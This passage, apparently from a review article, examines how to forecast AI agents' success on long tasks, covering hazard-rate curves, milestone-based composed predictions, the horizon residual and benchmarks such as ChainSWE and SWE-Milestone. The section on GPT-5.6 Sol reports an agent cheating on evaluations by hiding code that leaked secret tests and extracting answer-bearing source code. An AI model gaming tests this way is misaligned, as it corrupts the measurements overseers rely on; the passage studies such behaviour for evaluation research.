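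In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The values of k for agents cluster around 0.6, and the human value is about 0.37. Under a Weibull curve the hazard rate is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, so at ten times the length it is 40% as high for an agent and 23% for a person. If an agent and a person have the same 50% horizon, the person does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models have lower hazard rates at every length, but k has hardly changed.

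Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. Yet its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. This puzzled him, and he suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy.

METR's comparison of curves also suggests that differences in slope between models are mostly noise. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the results on the omitted family. A version of METR's curve that gives every model the same slope predicted best. The Weibull curve and METR's usual curve did about equally well.

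### Where the curves disagree

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 99% horizon under constant hazard is about 14 minutes. This is 16 hours multiplied by log 0.99 / log 0.5, or 0.0145. Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. For a 160-hour task, which is 10 times the 50% horizon, constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. The Weibull curve replaces the exponent 10 with 10⁰·⁶, or about 4, and gives 6%.

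The table adds METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, with the average slope from earlier.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 5.2 hours | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 50 seconds | 2.4 hours | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | 5 minutes | 3.2 hours | 12% |

All three curves pass through 50% at 16 hours. The constant-hazard curve predicts the highest success rates on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. A company that needs 99% reliability could give this agent jobs of up to a quarter of an hour according to one curve, but only jobs of less than a minute according to another.

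According to Ord, Hamilton found that the log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. In the table it is about six times as long, because the ratio depends on the slopes of the two curves, and the slopes in the table come from separate analyses. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

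Better data could settle the matter, but it would be hard to collect. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, and scoring errors would have to affect far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Estimates disagree even at an 80% success rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using methods from educational testing, gave each task its own difficulty instead of treating all tasks of equal length as equally hard. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, the length at which the model completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks, at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, disputed the claim that METR's method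 considers only tasks of average difficulty, because METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length. The reanalysis's author conceded that point but kept the lower estimate. Barry's own model, which also allows for varying difficulty, gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He thought the difference between his results and the reanalysis might come from tasks whose lengths are estimated, which add noise that the reanalysis counts as variation in difficulty.

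### What a falling hazard rate means

According to the title of Ord's revision, hazard rates decline "as a task goes on", which suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run continues. METR's data can't show this, because the short and long tasks are different tasks, and each run is recorded only as a pass or fail, without the point at which it went wrong. For tasks of the same length, an agent that misreads the instructions in its first step is scored the same as one that breaks the program in its last.

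A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard rate even if no agent became less likely to fail as it worked through a task, as in the second ten-step example in the previous section. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. The shape of the curve cannot rule it out, because every Weibull curve with k below 1 is exactly an average of constant-hazard curves with different rates, and so is every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. Even if METR had unlimited data that fitted Hamilton's curve perfectly, the hazard could still be constant within every task.

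By a rough calculation, the variation in difficulty would have to be large to produce a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Under constant hazard, the natural logarithm of the length at which an agent fails has a standard deviation of 1.28. Under a Weibull curve, the standard deviation is 1.28/k, or 2.14 for k = 0.6. If difficulty varies independently of length, its variance adds to the constant-hazard variance, so difficulty would need a standard deviation of √(2.14² − 1.28²), or about 1.7, on the same log scale. A task would then commonly be as hard as one five or six times longer or shorter.

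Variation on this scale is believable. On many tasks of similar length, GPT-5 either always succeeds or always fails, which shows that length leaves out much of what makes a task hard. In discussion of its reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* mentions that a sizeable proportion of tasks are as hard as ones 22 times longer. Errors in the estimated task lengths have the same effect as this variation. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. By the calculation above, errors of that size alone would make a constant hazard rate look like a Weibull curve with k of about 0.8.

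A mixture can also hide a hazard rate that rises during every run. Suppose k were 1.2 within each task, so that the hazard rate grew by 58% with every tenfold increase in length, perhaps because the agent's own mistakes accumulated in its context. The combined curve would still have a k of about 0.6 if difficulty commonly varied by a factor of a little over six, instead of five or six. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise as agents work.

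Some risks also arise only once per task, however long the task is, such as misunderstanding what the user wants or saving the answer in the wrong format. A 1% risk of this kind adds 60 times as much risk per minute to a three-minute task as to a three-hour one, so the fitted hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. One would expect such risks to cause occasional failures on very easy tasks, which METR observed.

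Agents may also recover from errors, which would depart from Ord's model of a task as a chain of subtasks with a fixed risk of failure at each. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. The newer model seems better at changing course after a mistake. But half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, by submitting nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked, and Ord's chain describes that behaviour poorly too.

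The best way to run an agent depends on which explanation is right. A long uninterrupted session is safer than a series of fresh starts if agents really become steadier as they work, but fresh starts are safer if mistakes accumulate and a mixture of tasks hides it. Telling the two apart requires success rates measured stage by stage within the same tasks, which the next section covers.

### When length does not predict difficulty

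Ord's explanation only works if longer tasks contain more things that can go wrong, which is often not the case outside METR's suite. METR fitted the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks and found that the slope varies greatly between them.

The curve of success rate against length is nearly flat for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend, METR calculated that the model's success rate would drop below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long film may still depend on a few moments, so the number of steps needn't grow with the film. METR concluded that a time horizon made little sense for these questions. Price is also a poor measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where o1 did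 not do significantly worse on more expensive jobs.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the slope is much steeper than on METR's own suite. METR assumed that hard problems take people about five times as long as easy ones, and calculated that the ratio would have to be about 40 for the slopes to match. The LiveCodeBench slope corresponds to a β of about 2. Treating the fitted curve as a survival curve implies a hazard rate that rises with length up to about the 50% horizon, the opposite of Hamilton's finding, but it is implausible that agents become more likely to fail as they work through a programming problem. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length, although it has little confidence in its time estimates for them.

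The horizons differ even more than the slopes. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on benchmarks where agents operate a computer through its visual interface than on software and reasoning tasks. Even a curve that fits programming results well therefore can't predict how well the same model will fill in web forms.

Tasks within one domain also differ in ways that their length doesn't reflect. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a resource that the agent can use up. With each additional point, the success rate fell about eight percentage points further below what length alone predicted. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's curve would therefore probably overestimate success rates on such work, even at lengths the suite covers.

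The length of a task depends on who does it. Adding simple comments to ten files in METR's own code repository took the people who maintain the code less than five minutes, but took an outside contractor 93 minutes. Agents failed this task in all 30 attempts, which is surprising if it is a five-minute task but much less surprising if it takes an hour and a half. A company that looks up its experienced staff's task times on METR's curve will expect too much of the agent.

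### How the scoring of cheating moved GPT-5.6 Sol

Fitting any of these curves requires scoring every run as a pass or a fail. The results can depend heavily on how runs with cheating are scored, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

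METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Scoring the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. When METR discarded them, several of its most informative long tasks had no data left. The estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

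If all three horizons had the average slope from earlier, the forecast success rate on a 160-hour task would be 9% when cheating counts as failure, 33% when METR discards it and at least 61% when it counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

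Scoring cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether an agent can do the work properly. It isn't useful for measuring harm, because an agent that broke into the test system gets the same score as one that wrote a faulty program. An evaluator interested in harm could fit a separate curve for the rate of cheating, to see whether it rises with task length. That curve might apply only under the test's conditions, since METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

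## Predictions composed from short trials, compared with complete runs

An evaluator can divide a long task into stages, measure the agent's success rate at each stage in checkpoint trials, and multiply the rates to predict the success rate of a complete run. Unlike a curve fitted to task lengths, this method takes account of what happens inside the task. Few studies make it possible to compare such predictions with complete runs, and those that do use tasks with only a handful of stages. The predictions were too low in one study and slightly too high in another.

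### The milestone method

The best-known version comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which Mary Phuong and colleagues wanted to estimate how likely an agent was to complete dangerous tasks that it almost never completed in practice. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at the start of each one. They then multiply the milestone success rates to get an estimate for the whole task. This is the chain rule from the first section, except that the agent starts each milestone from a solution written by a person instead of from its own earlier work.

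The method needs far fewer runs than counting complete successes. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes one run in 400. An evaluator who does 100 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If each milestone is half the work, 100 trials at each take about as much work as 100 full runs but produce about five successes per milestone. The standard error of the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding milestones never increases the variance, as long as the agent must pass them all, in order, to complete the task.

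If the agent fails every trial at some milestone, the product is zero, which is a poor estimate of a small risk. A later section covers the risk bound that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive from such results.

Phuong and colleagues had another method for milestones the agent could not pass. At each step, the model generates several possible continuations, which are ranked by their probability under the model, and an expert picks the first useful one. If the expert picks the continuation ranked i, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). Every step therefore at least halves the estimated probability, even when the first continuation is always useful. In one of Højmark and colleagues' test tasks, the agent has to double a number repeatedly, with eight submissions. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate from this method was 0.4%, or about (1/2)^8.

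### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. The tasks involved running Python programs, using a terminal and solving logic or mathematics problems, and several came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, a choice that favours the method. They did 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials of each milestone, using GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the others.

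They scored the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading required only the correct final answer. The table shows five of the tasks and the average of all ten.

| Task | Milestones | Predicted | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow clues through folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
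| Calculate a volume of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Use a Fibonacci number | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Average of all ten | | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Under strict grading, the full-run rate fell outside the prediction's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task, which required the agent to modify a program twice. Even that may be chance, because the full-run rate of 1% is one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the interval, 100 runs would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

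This agreement follows largely from how the trials were started. After the first milestone, Højmark and colleagues started each trial from a saved run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a human-written solution. The agent continued with the same text in its context and the same number of messages left. The trials therefore measured the conditional probabilities that the chain rule multiplies, and their product had to match the success rate of complete runs, apart from sampling error. The result confirms that the calculation works, but it doesn't show whether an agent does equally well from a state prepared by a person.

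Under outcome grading, the full-run rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Two of these misses were narrow enough to be sampling error in the full runs, but others were large. In the folder task, 33 of the 100 runs got the right final answer without submitting the right answer at every milestone. Højmark and colleagues explain that fixed milestones cover only some of the ways to succeed. An agent can fill in a crossword in almost any order, and someone debugging a large program may have several good places to start.

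Both the method and its test date from an earlier generation of agents. The runs were limited to 30 messages, so they show little about the effect of a long history. They do show that a composed prediction can be too low, which gives false reassurance when the capability is dangerous. For example, an evaluator might report a 39% chance that an agent can carry out an attack when the true chance is 79%.

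### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose measuring the gap between prediction and complete runs with a single number, the horizon residual:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

The residual is ln(P_expected / P_observed), where P_expected is the composed prediction and P_observed is the success rate in complete runs. It is positive if complete runs do worse than predicted and negative if they do better. In the first section's example of four repairs, the predicted success rate is 41% and the observed rate is 10%, so the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or 1.41, and complete runs succeed about a quarter as often as predicted. For the folder task under outcome grading, the residual is ln(0.39 / 0.79), or about −0.7.

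If the full runs have the same stages as the trials, the residual splits into one term per stage. Let qᵢ be the success rate at stage i in checkpoint trials, and rᵢ the success rate at stage i among full runs that passed all the earlier stages. Then

Γ = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

Peng and colleagues give illustrative terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. If the agent succeeds in 80% of the checkpoint trials for each repair, these terms correspond to success rates of about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% in the full run. Success drops most in the third repair, but the cause may lie earlier. A careless edit during the first repair might do no damage until the agent reaches the part of the program that depends on it.

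Each rᵢ counts only the runs that reached stage i. Including other runs can make an agent seem worse at a stage than it is. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, found that most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent failures to reuse a state from earlier in the task came from never reaching that state.

The residual is hard to measure precisely. If the evaluator does mᵢ independent trials of stage i and m₀ independent full runs, its variance is approximately

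Var(Γ) ≈ Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed)

With 100 trials of each repair and 100 full runs, the four repairs contribute 0.01 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.09. The standard error is 0.32, and the 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.8 to 2.0. The success rate on full runs could therefore be lower than predicted by a factor of 2.2 to 7.6. More repair trials would hardly narrow this range, because 90% of the variance comes from the full runs, which are more expensive. If no full run succeeds, the estimated residual is infinite.

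The formula also assumes that all the estimates are independent, which they are not if they use the same tasks. Positive covariance between trials and full runs makes the formula overstate the residual's variance, because the residual is a difference between two logarithms. Peng and colleagues write that it makes the formula understate the variance, but that is the effect of positive covariance among the stage estimates. They recommend resampling whole tasks, with all their trials and runs, to see how much the residual varies, which accounts for both kinds of covariance.

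Scoring errors can be as large as the residual. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which reviewers disagreed with 1.4% of verdicts from tests written by hand for the benchmark, but 32.4% of verdicts from tests taken from the original software projects.

The residual is still a proposal. Peng and colleagues report no measurements of their own, and they found that none of the nine earlier studies they compared carried out the full procedure, from stage trials and a declared prediction to complete runs and follow-up experiments.

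### What a checkpoint trial changes

The residual depends on how the evaluator prepares the checkpoint trials, even if the full runs stay the same. In the full run, for example, the agent starts the third of the four repairs with code it has already edited twice, a context full of earlier work, and a general instruction to get the program working. A checkpoint trial can change any of these.

Suppose the evaluator resets the code to a state in which the first two repairs are correct. The trial then measures how well the agent makes the third repair in a sound program. If the agent does worse on that repair in the full run, its own earlier edits may be responsible.

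A trial that keeps the agent's code but clears its context preserves any damage to the program while removing the old error messages and abandoned plans. It also removes everything useful the agent had learned about how the program works, so the trial could come out better or worse than the full run.

The evaluator might also reveal the stage goal by telling the agent which function is broken. In the full run, the agent would have to find the fault itself, which may be the hardest part of the job. The trial and the full run could therefore give different results even if the agent's history had no effect.

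As an invented example, suppose the agent makes the third repair in 44% of the full runs that reach it, and would make it in 75% of trials with the code reset, 50% with the context cleared and 60% with the goal revealed. The third stage would then add 0.53, 0.13 or 0.31 to the residual, respectively, because each trial measures the effect of a different change. Many coding benchmarks make all three changes at once by giving the agent a clean copy of the code, an empty context and a description of one bug.

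The step budget can also differ. Four separate trials of 100 steps each allow 400 steps in total, so comparing them with a full run limited to 100 steps also measures the effect of the smaller budget.

The prepared stages may not fit together. In stage 1, an agent might store dates as text, which is a valid solution, while the reference solution stores them as numbers. If the stage 2 trial starts from the reference solution, it measures the agent's success rate when working from a program that the agent would never have produced.

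Peng and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to fix the starting states, the information and the budgets before any full runs. Evaluators should also repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and draw a conclusion only if the residual keeps its sign. For forecasting, the most relevant trials probably start with the history the agent would really have, as the bounds from imitation learning suggest.

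### Bugs fixed one after another

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, measured how much agents lose by working on code that they have already changed. They collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all, in which the original fixes touched overlapping code. All but three chains have exactly three bugs. Seven models worked through the chains in three modes:

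| Mode | Code at the start of each bug | Context | Bugs fixed | Whole chains fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Earlier bugs correctly fixed | Fresh | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| Sequential | The agent's own earlier patches | Fresh | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| Sequential with memory | The agent's own earlier patches | Kept | 36.9% | 16.7% |

The figures are averages over the seven models and three ways of managing the context. In every mode, the agent received a description of the current bug and had up to 100 turns to fix it. The goal and the turn limit therefore stay the same, while the code and the context change separately.

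The average agent's rate fell by 22 percentage points per bug when it inherited its own code, and keeping the old conversation made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues suggest that the damage is already in the code and that a better record of past work can't undo it. GPT-5.5 was the exception, and its rate rose from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the conversation.

The drop does not occur because bugs later in the chains are harder. In oracle mode, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, while in sequential mode it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. The rates for first bugs are similar because both modes start from the same code. The comparison may slightly overstate the damage at later positions, since the oracle code contains the correct fixes and tests for earlier, related bugs, which could give the agent hints.

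Agents damaged the code by changing too much or too little. In one chain, the original fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, the original fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, changing too little caused about nine times as many as changing too much.

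In the setup that kept the full record in context, 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed when starting from the correct code. Chance differences between attempts probably explain little of this, because the success rate on second bugs fell from 64.3% to 39.3% in that setup. For the rate to fall that far, at least 41% of the failures on second bugs had to be on bugs the models could fix from the correct code, and Jin and colleagues counted 43%.

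### A composed prediction for whole chains

The share of whole chains fixed fell from 20.0% to 17.0%, a much smaller drop than in the share of bugs fixed. Jin and colleagues consider the whole-chain measure less informative, because one missed bug makes the whole chain fail. However, it is more useful than the share of bugs fixed for predicting complete runs.

In oracle mode, the agent attempts each bug in a chain as a separate trial, starting from correct code. For any one chain, the chance that all three attempts succeed is q₁ × q₂ × q₃. The 20.0% is the average of this product over the chains, so it is a composed prediction. The 17.0% is the success rate observed when the agent works through the chain on its own code. The horizon residual is ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16. ChainSWE's whole-chain scores in effect provide a composed prediction, although Peng and colleagues list it among the studies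 that don't compose one.

The prediction was therefore quite good. With 100 chains, the standard error for one model in one setup is about 0.3, so the prediction may have been exactly right for some models. The whole-chain rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and setup, stayed the same in two and rose in two. That suggests a real shortfall, although the combinations are not independent tests because they all use the same 100 chains.

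The agent's success falls by 36.5% on single bugs but only 15% on whole chains because the single-bug figure includes bugs that the agent attempted after failing an earlier one, when the chain had already failed. The chain rule uses only the success rate after earlier successes. The whole-chain results suggest that an agent that has really fixed the first two bugs leaves the code in nearly as good a state for the third as the original maintainers did.

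Multiplying the sequential rates for each position gives a badly wrong answer for the same reason. For GPT-5.5, the product is 0.625 × 0.405 × 0.282, or 7%, but the model completed 23% of chains. Its failures clustered in the same chains, like the errors in the first section's example of right and wrong steps.

Multiplying the average oracle rates is also a mistake, but in the other direction. For GPT-5.5 it gives 33%, while the model fixed every bug in only 23.7% of chains in oracle mode. A likely reason is that Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of its bugs from correct code. Many of the remaining chains may therefore have two easy bugs and one hard one, which gives a high average per bug but few complete chains. Using the 33% would give a residual of 0.37 for GPT-5.5, while the correct comparison, 23.7% against 22.7%, gives 0.04.

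The small residual is reassuring only about whether everything goes right. If the concern is harm, an agent's behaviour after its first failure matters a great deal, because the agent continues the task. In about 40% of the failures that Jin and colleagues attributed to the agent's earlier patches, the agent's new edit broke something that had worked before.

A run of three bugs is also much shorter than a long run. The residual of 0.16 arose over two handovers of code from one bug to the next. If every further handover had the same effect, an agent would complete a 30-stage job about a tenth as often as predicted. Nobody knows whether the effect per handover stays constant, grows or disappears. The benchmark *SWE-Marathon*, which a later section covers, has much longer runs but no matching trials of separate stages.

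### Scores on longer software projects

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, used longer sequences. They reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as a new feature, with a graph of their dependencies. In the independent setting, the agent starts every milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous setting, it builds on its own code from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenHands agent framework, averaged 1,970 turns and seven and a half hours per project.

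Models scored about 80% or more on independent milestones, but the best continuous score, by Claude Opus 4.6, was 38.03%. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously. For several reasons, the independent scores are not composed predictions of the continuous runs, so these gaps are not failed predictions.

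The scores are not probabilities of success. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate recall, the share of the required tests that the agent makes pass, and precision, which is roughly the number of tests it fixed divided by the number it fixed or broke. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 12 of 17 required tests and breaks two others scores 78% without completing the milestone, so multiplying such scores would not give a probability. Deng and colleagues also report how often agents fully complete a milestone. In the continuous setting, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 13.37%.

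The continuous score is also an average over milestones, so it corresponds to the per-bug figures in ChainSWE, not to a success rate for whole projects. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each milestone, the composed prediction for a project with the average 14 milestones would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. That prediction should be compared with the share of projects in which the agent completed every milestone, which could be above or below 4% when the continuous score is 38%.

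A proper prediction would also have to account for the dependency graph. A failure early in a chain of dependencies can affect every later milestone in the chain, but it needn't affect milestones that don't depend on it. Peng and colleagues point out that the graph comes from the project's history, so it may include dependencies that another valid solution would not have.

The results still contain useful evidence about history. Total scores grew almost steadily across the milestones in the independent setting but levelled off in the continuous one, so the levelling off is not mainly due to harder milestones at the end. In the continuous setting, recall kept growing while precision levelled off, which means agents could still write new features but couldn't keep the old ones working.

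The scoring may amplify this effect. If an agent breaks 40 tests early and never repairs them, they can count against every later milestone that requires those tests to pass. An agent that then passes all 17 required tests would have a precision of about 31% and a score of 47%. Some of the decline in later scores may reflect the same broken tests being counted repeatedly rather than new mistakes.

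### When complete runs do better than predicted

The product rule allows one attempt at each stage, but an agent in a complete run can often try again. Suppose it can retry each of the four repairs once, and each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success. Its success rate per repair rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all four rises from 41% to 85%. If the failures come from repairs the agent cannot do, retrying doesn't help and the chance stays at 41%. GPT-5's consistent failures on some of METR's tasks suggest that many failures are of this kind.

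The value of a retry also depends on how much progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare an agent that returns to the start after every failure with one that keeps all the milestones it has passed. For a task with two milestones and a 10% chance of passing each, a single pass with no retries succeeds 1% of the time. If the agent can make 20 attempts at individual milestones, it completes the task 16% of the time when a failure sends it back to the start and 61% of the time when it keeps its progress.

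Feedback makes later attempts better than earlier ones. An agent may learn from a failed test which line is wrong, but it doesn't get this information in a checkpoint trial that ends at the first failure. Agents also learn things in one stage that help in another, which may be why GPT-5.5 did better in ChainSWE when it kept its conversation. In two combinations of model and setup, agents fixed slightly more whole chains when they worked from their own code than when they worked from correct code. Jin and colleagues attribute this to helpful traces of earlier correct fixes, but the larger of the two gains was only two chains out of 100.

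The other common reason is that an agent can complete a task in a way the milestones leave out, which explains the result on the folder task in Højmark and colleagues' test. The more open-ended the task, the less likely an evaluator's milestones are to include every way to complete it.

For such tasks, Peng and colleagues recommend replacing the simple product with a simulation that includes retries, detours and returns to earlier stages. The evaluator then needs a probability for each of these moves as well as for success at each stage. Those probabilities may depend on what the agent has already tried, so the evaluator again has to choose states that are detailed enough.

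A safety estimate has to rule out these advantages or allow for them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that nothing that happens earlier in a deployment run gives the agent a better chance at a milestone than it had in the prepared trials, and that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They acknowledge that the trials do not test whether success rates carry over in this way.

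### Predicting from simpler skills

All these methods require the evaluator to divide the long task into stages. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing general skills that long tasks might require, such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of these skills and compared models' results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which each task is a single real bug.

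One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps also correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds. Brown and colleagues used the results to predict SWE-bench scores, and the predictions were correct but had large error bars.

A correlation of 0.95 would be very useful if it held up. The typical prediction error would be about 31% of the standard deviation in scores between models, or about five percentage points if that standard deviation were 15 points. But a correlation measured across only a few models is uncertain. With ten models, the 95% interval around 0.95 would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. The best of several tests is also likely to look better than it is, because the researchers pick it after seeing the results.

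A more basic problem with using these tests to forecast long runs is that newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so many unrelated tests will correlate with SWE-bench. The correlation might help an evaluator guess how a new model will score on a benchmark that older models have already taken. But the evaluator can't use it to calculate how the same model will perform when it works ten times longer than in any existing test, or whether its own earlier mistakes will make its later work worse.

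## Experiments that change the agent's history

The agent's history is one of several reasons a complete run can turn out worse than a composed prediction. Researchers can isolate the effect of history by keeping the current task the same and changing only what came before it. In such experiments, earlier mistakes and half-specified requests often made language models perform worse on work they could otherwise do. The effect varies widely between models and tasks, so no single correction would work for every forecast.

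### What an edited history can test

The evaluator chooses a coarse state x and two histories, h and h′, that both lead to it. If the Markov assumption holds for that state, then

P(next outcome | x, h) = P(next outcome | x, h′)

To check this, the evaluator writes each history into the agent's context, restarts the agent many times from each one and compares the results. A clear difference shows that the label x leaves out something relevant. The two contexts are different full states, so the result doesn't contradict the argument that an agent is Markov over its full state.

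Editing the history lets the evaluator decide where the errors go, and so test whether early errors cause later ones. Comparing natural runs that have many errors with those that have few would work less well. A hard task causes errors both early and late, so the two would be correlated even if the early errors had no effect.

In any experiment of this kind, equal results for one pair of histories don't rule out a difference for another pair. The experiment also needs enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 100 trials per history, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% is only twice its standard error.

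### The running-total task

The most detailed experiment uses a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word stands for −64, the right answer is −7.

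A turn counts as correct if the model updates its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that reports 60 instead of 57, and then −4 instead of −7, has made only one mistake, so an early mistake doesn't automatically lower the score on all later turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were free of mistakes after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share would have fallen below half only after 69 turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

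Some of this decline may occur because later turns are harder, not because the history is longer. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a look-up, while by turn 100 the model must usually add to a number in the hundreds. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up and adding separately, models were nearly perfect at both. The models did worse when they had to add each new number to their own running total, and worse still when they also had to look the number up. Comparing turn 1 with turn 100 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a longer context.

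### Healed and corrupted histories

To hold the turn number constant, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of wrong answers in advance and measured accuracy at turn 100. A "healed" history contained no errors.

With a healed history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than on the first turn, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they increased the share of wrong answers in the history. This further drop is self-conditioning, in which the model makes more mistakes because its context contains its own earlier mistakes, or inserted ones that look like its own.

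Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a healed history, but they still lost accuracy as the share of errors in the history rose. The size of this drop is less certain than for smaller models, because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples for the large models, compared with 100 for the smaller ones.

The suggested explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way. A wrong sum is more likely after a transcript full of wrong sums than after one full of right sums. The same tendency is useful when a user puts worked examples in the prompt, because the model continues the pattern.

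For these models, the label "turn 100" is too coarse. It would have to record both the length of the context and the share of earlier answers that were wrong. That share is hard to record in a deployment because nobody has graded the agent's earlier answers, so the evaluator would have to treat it as a hidden state.

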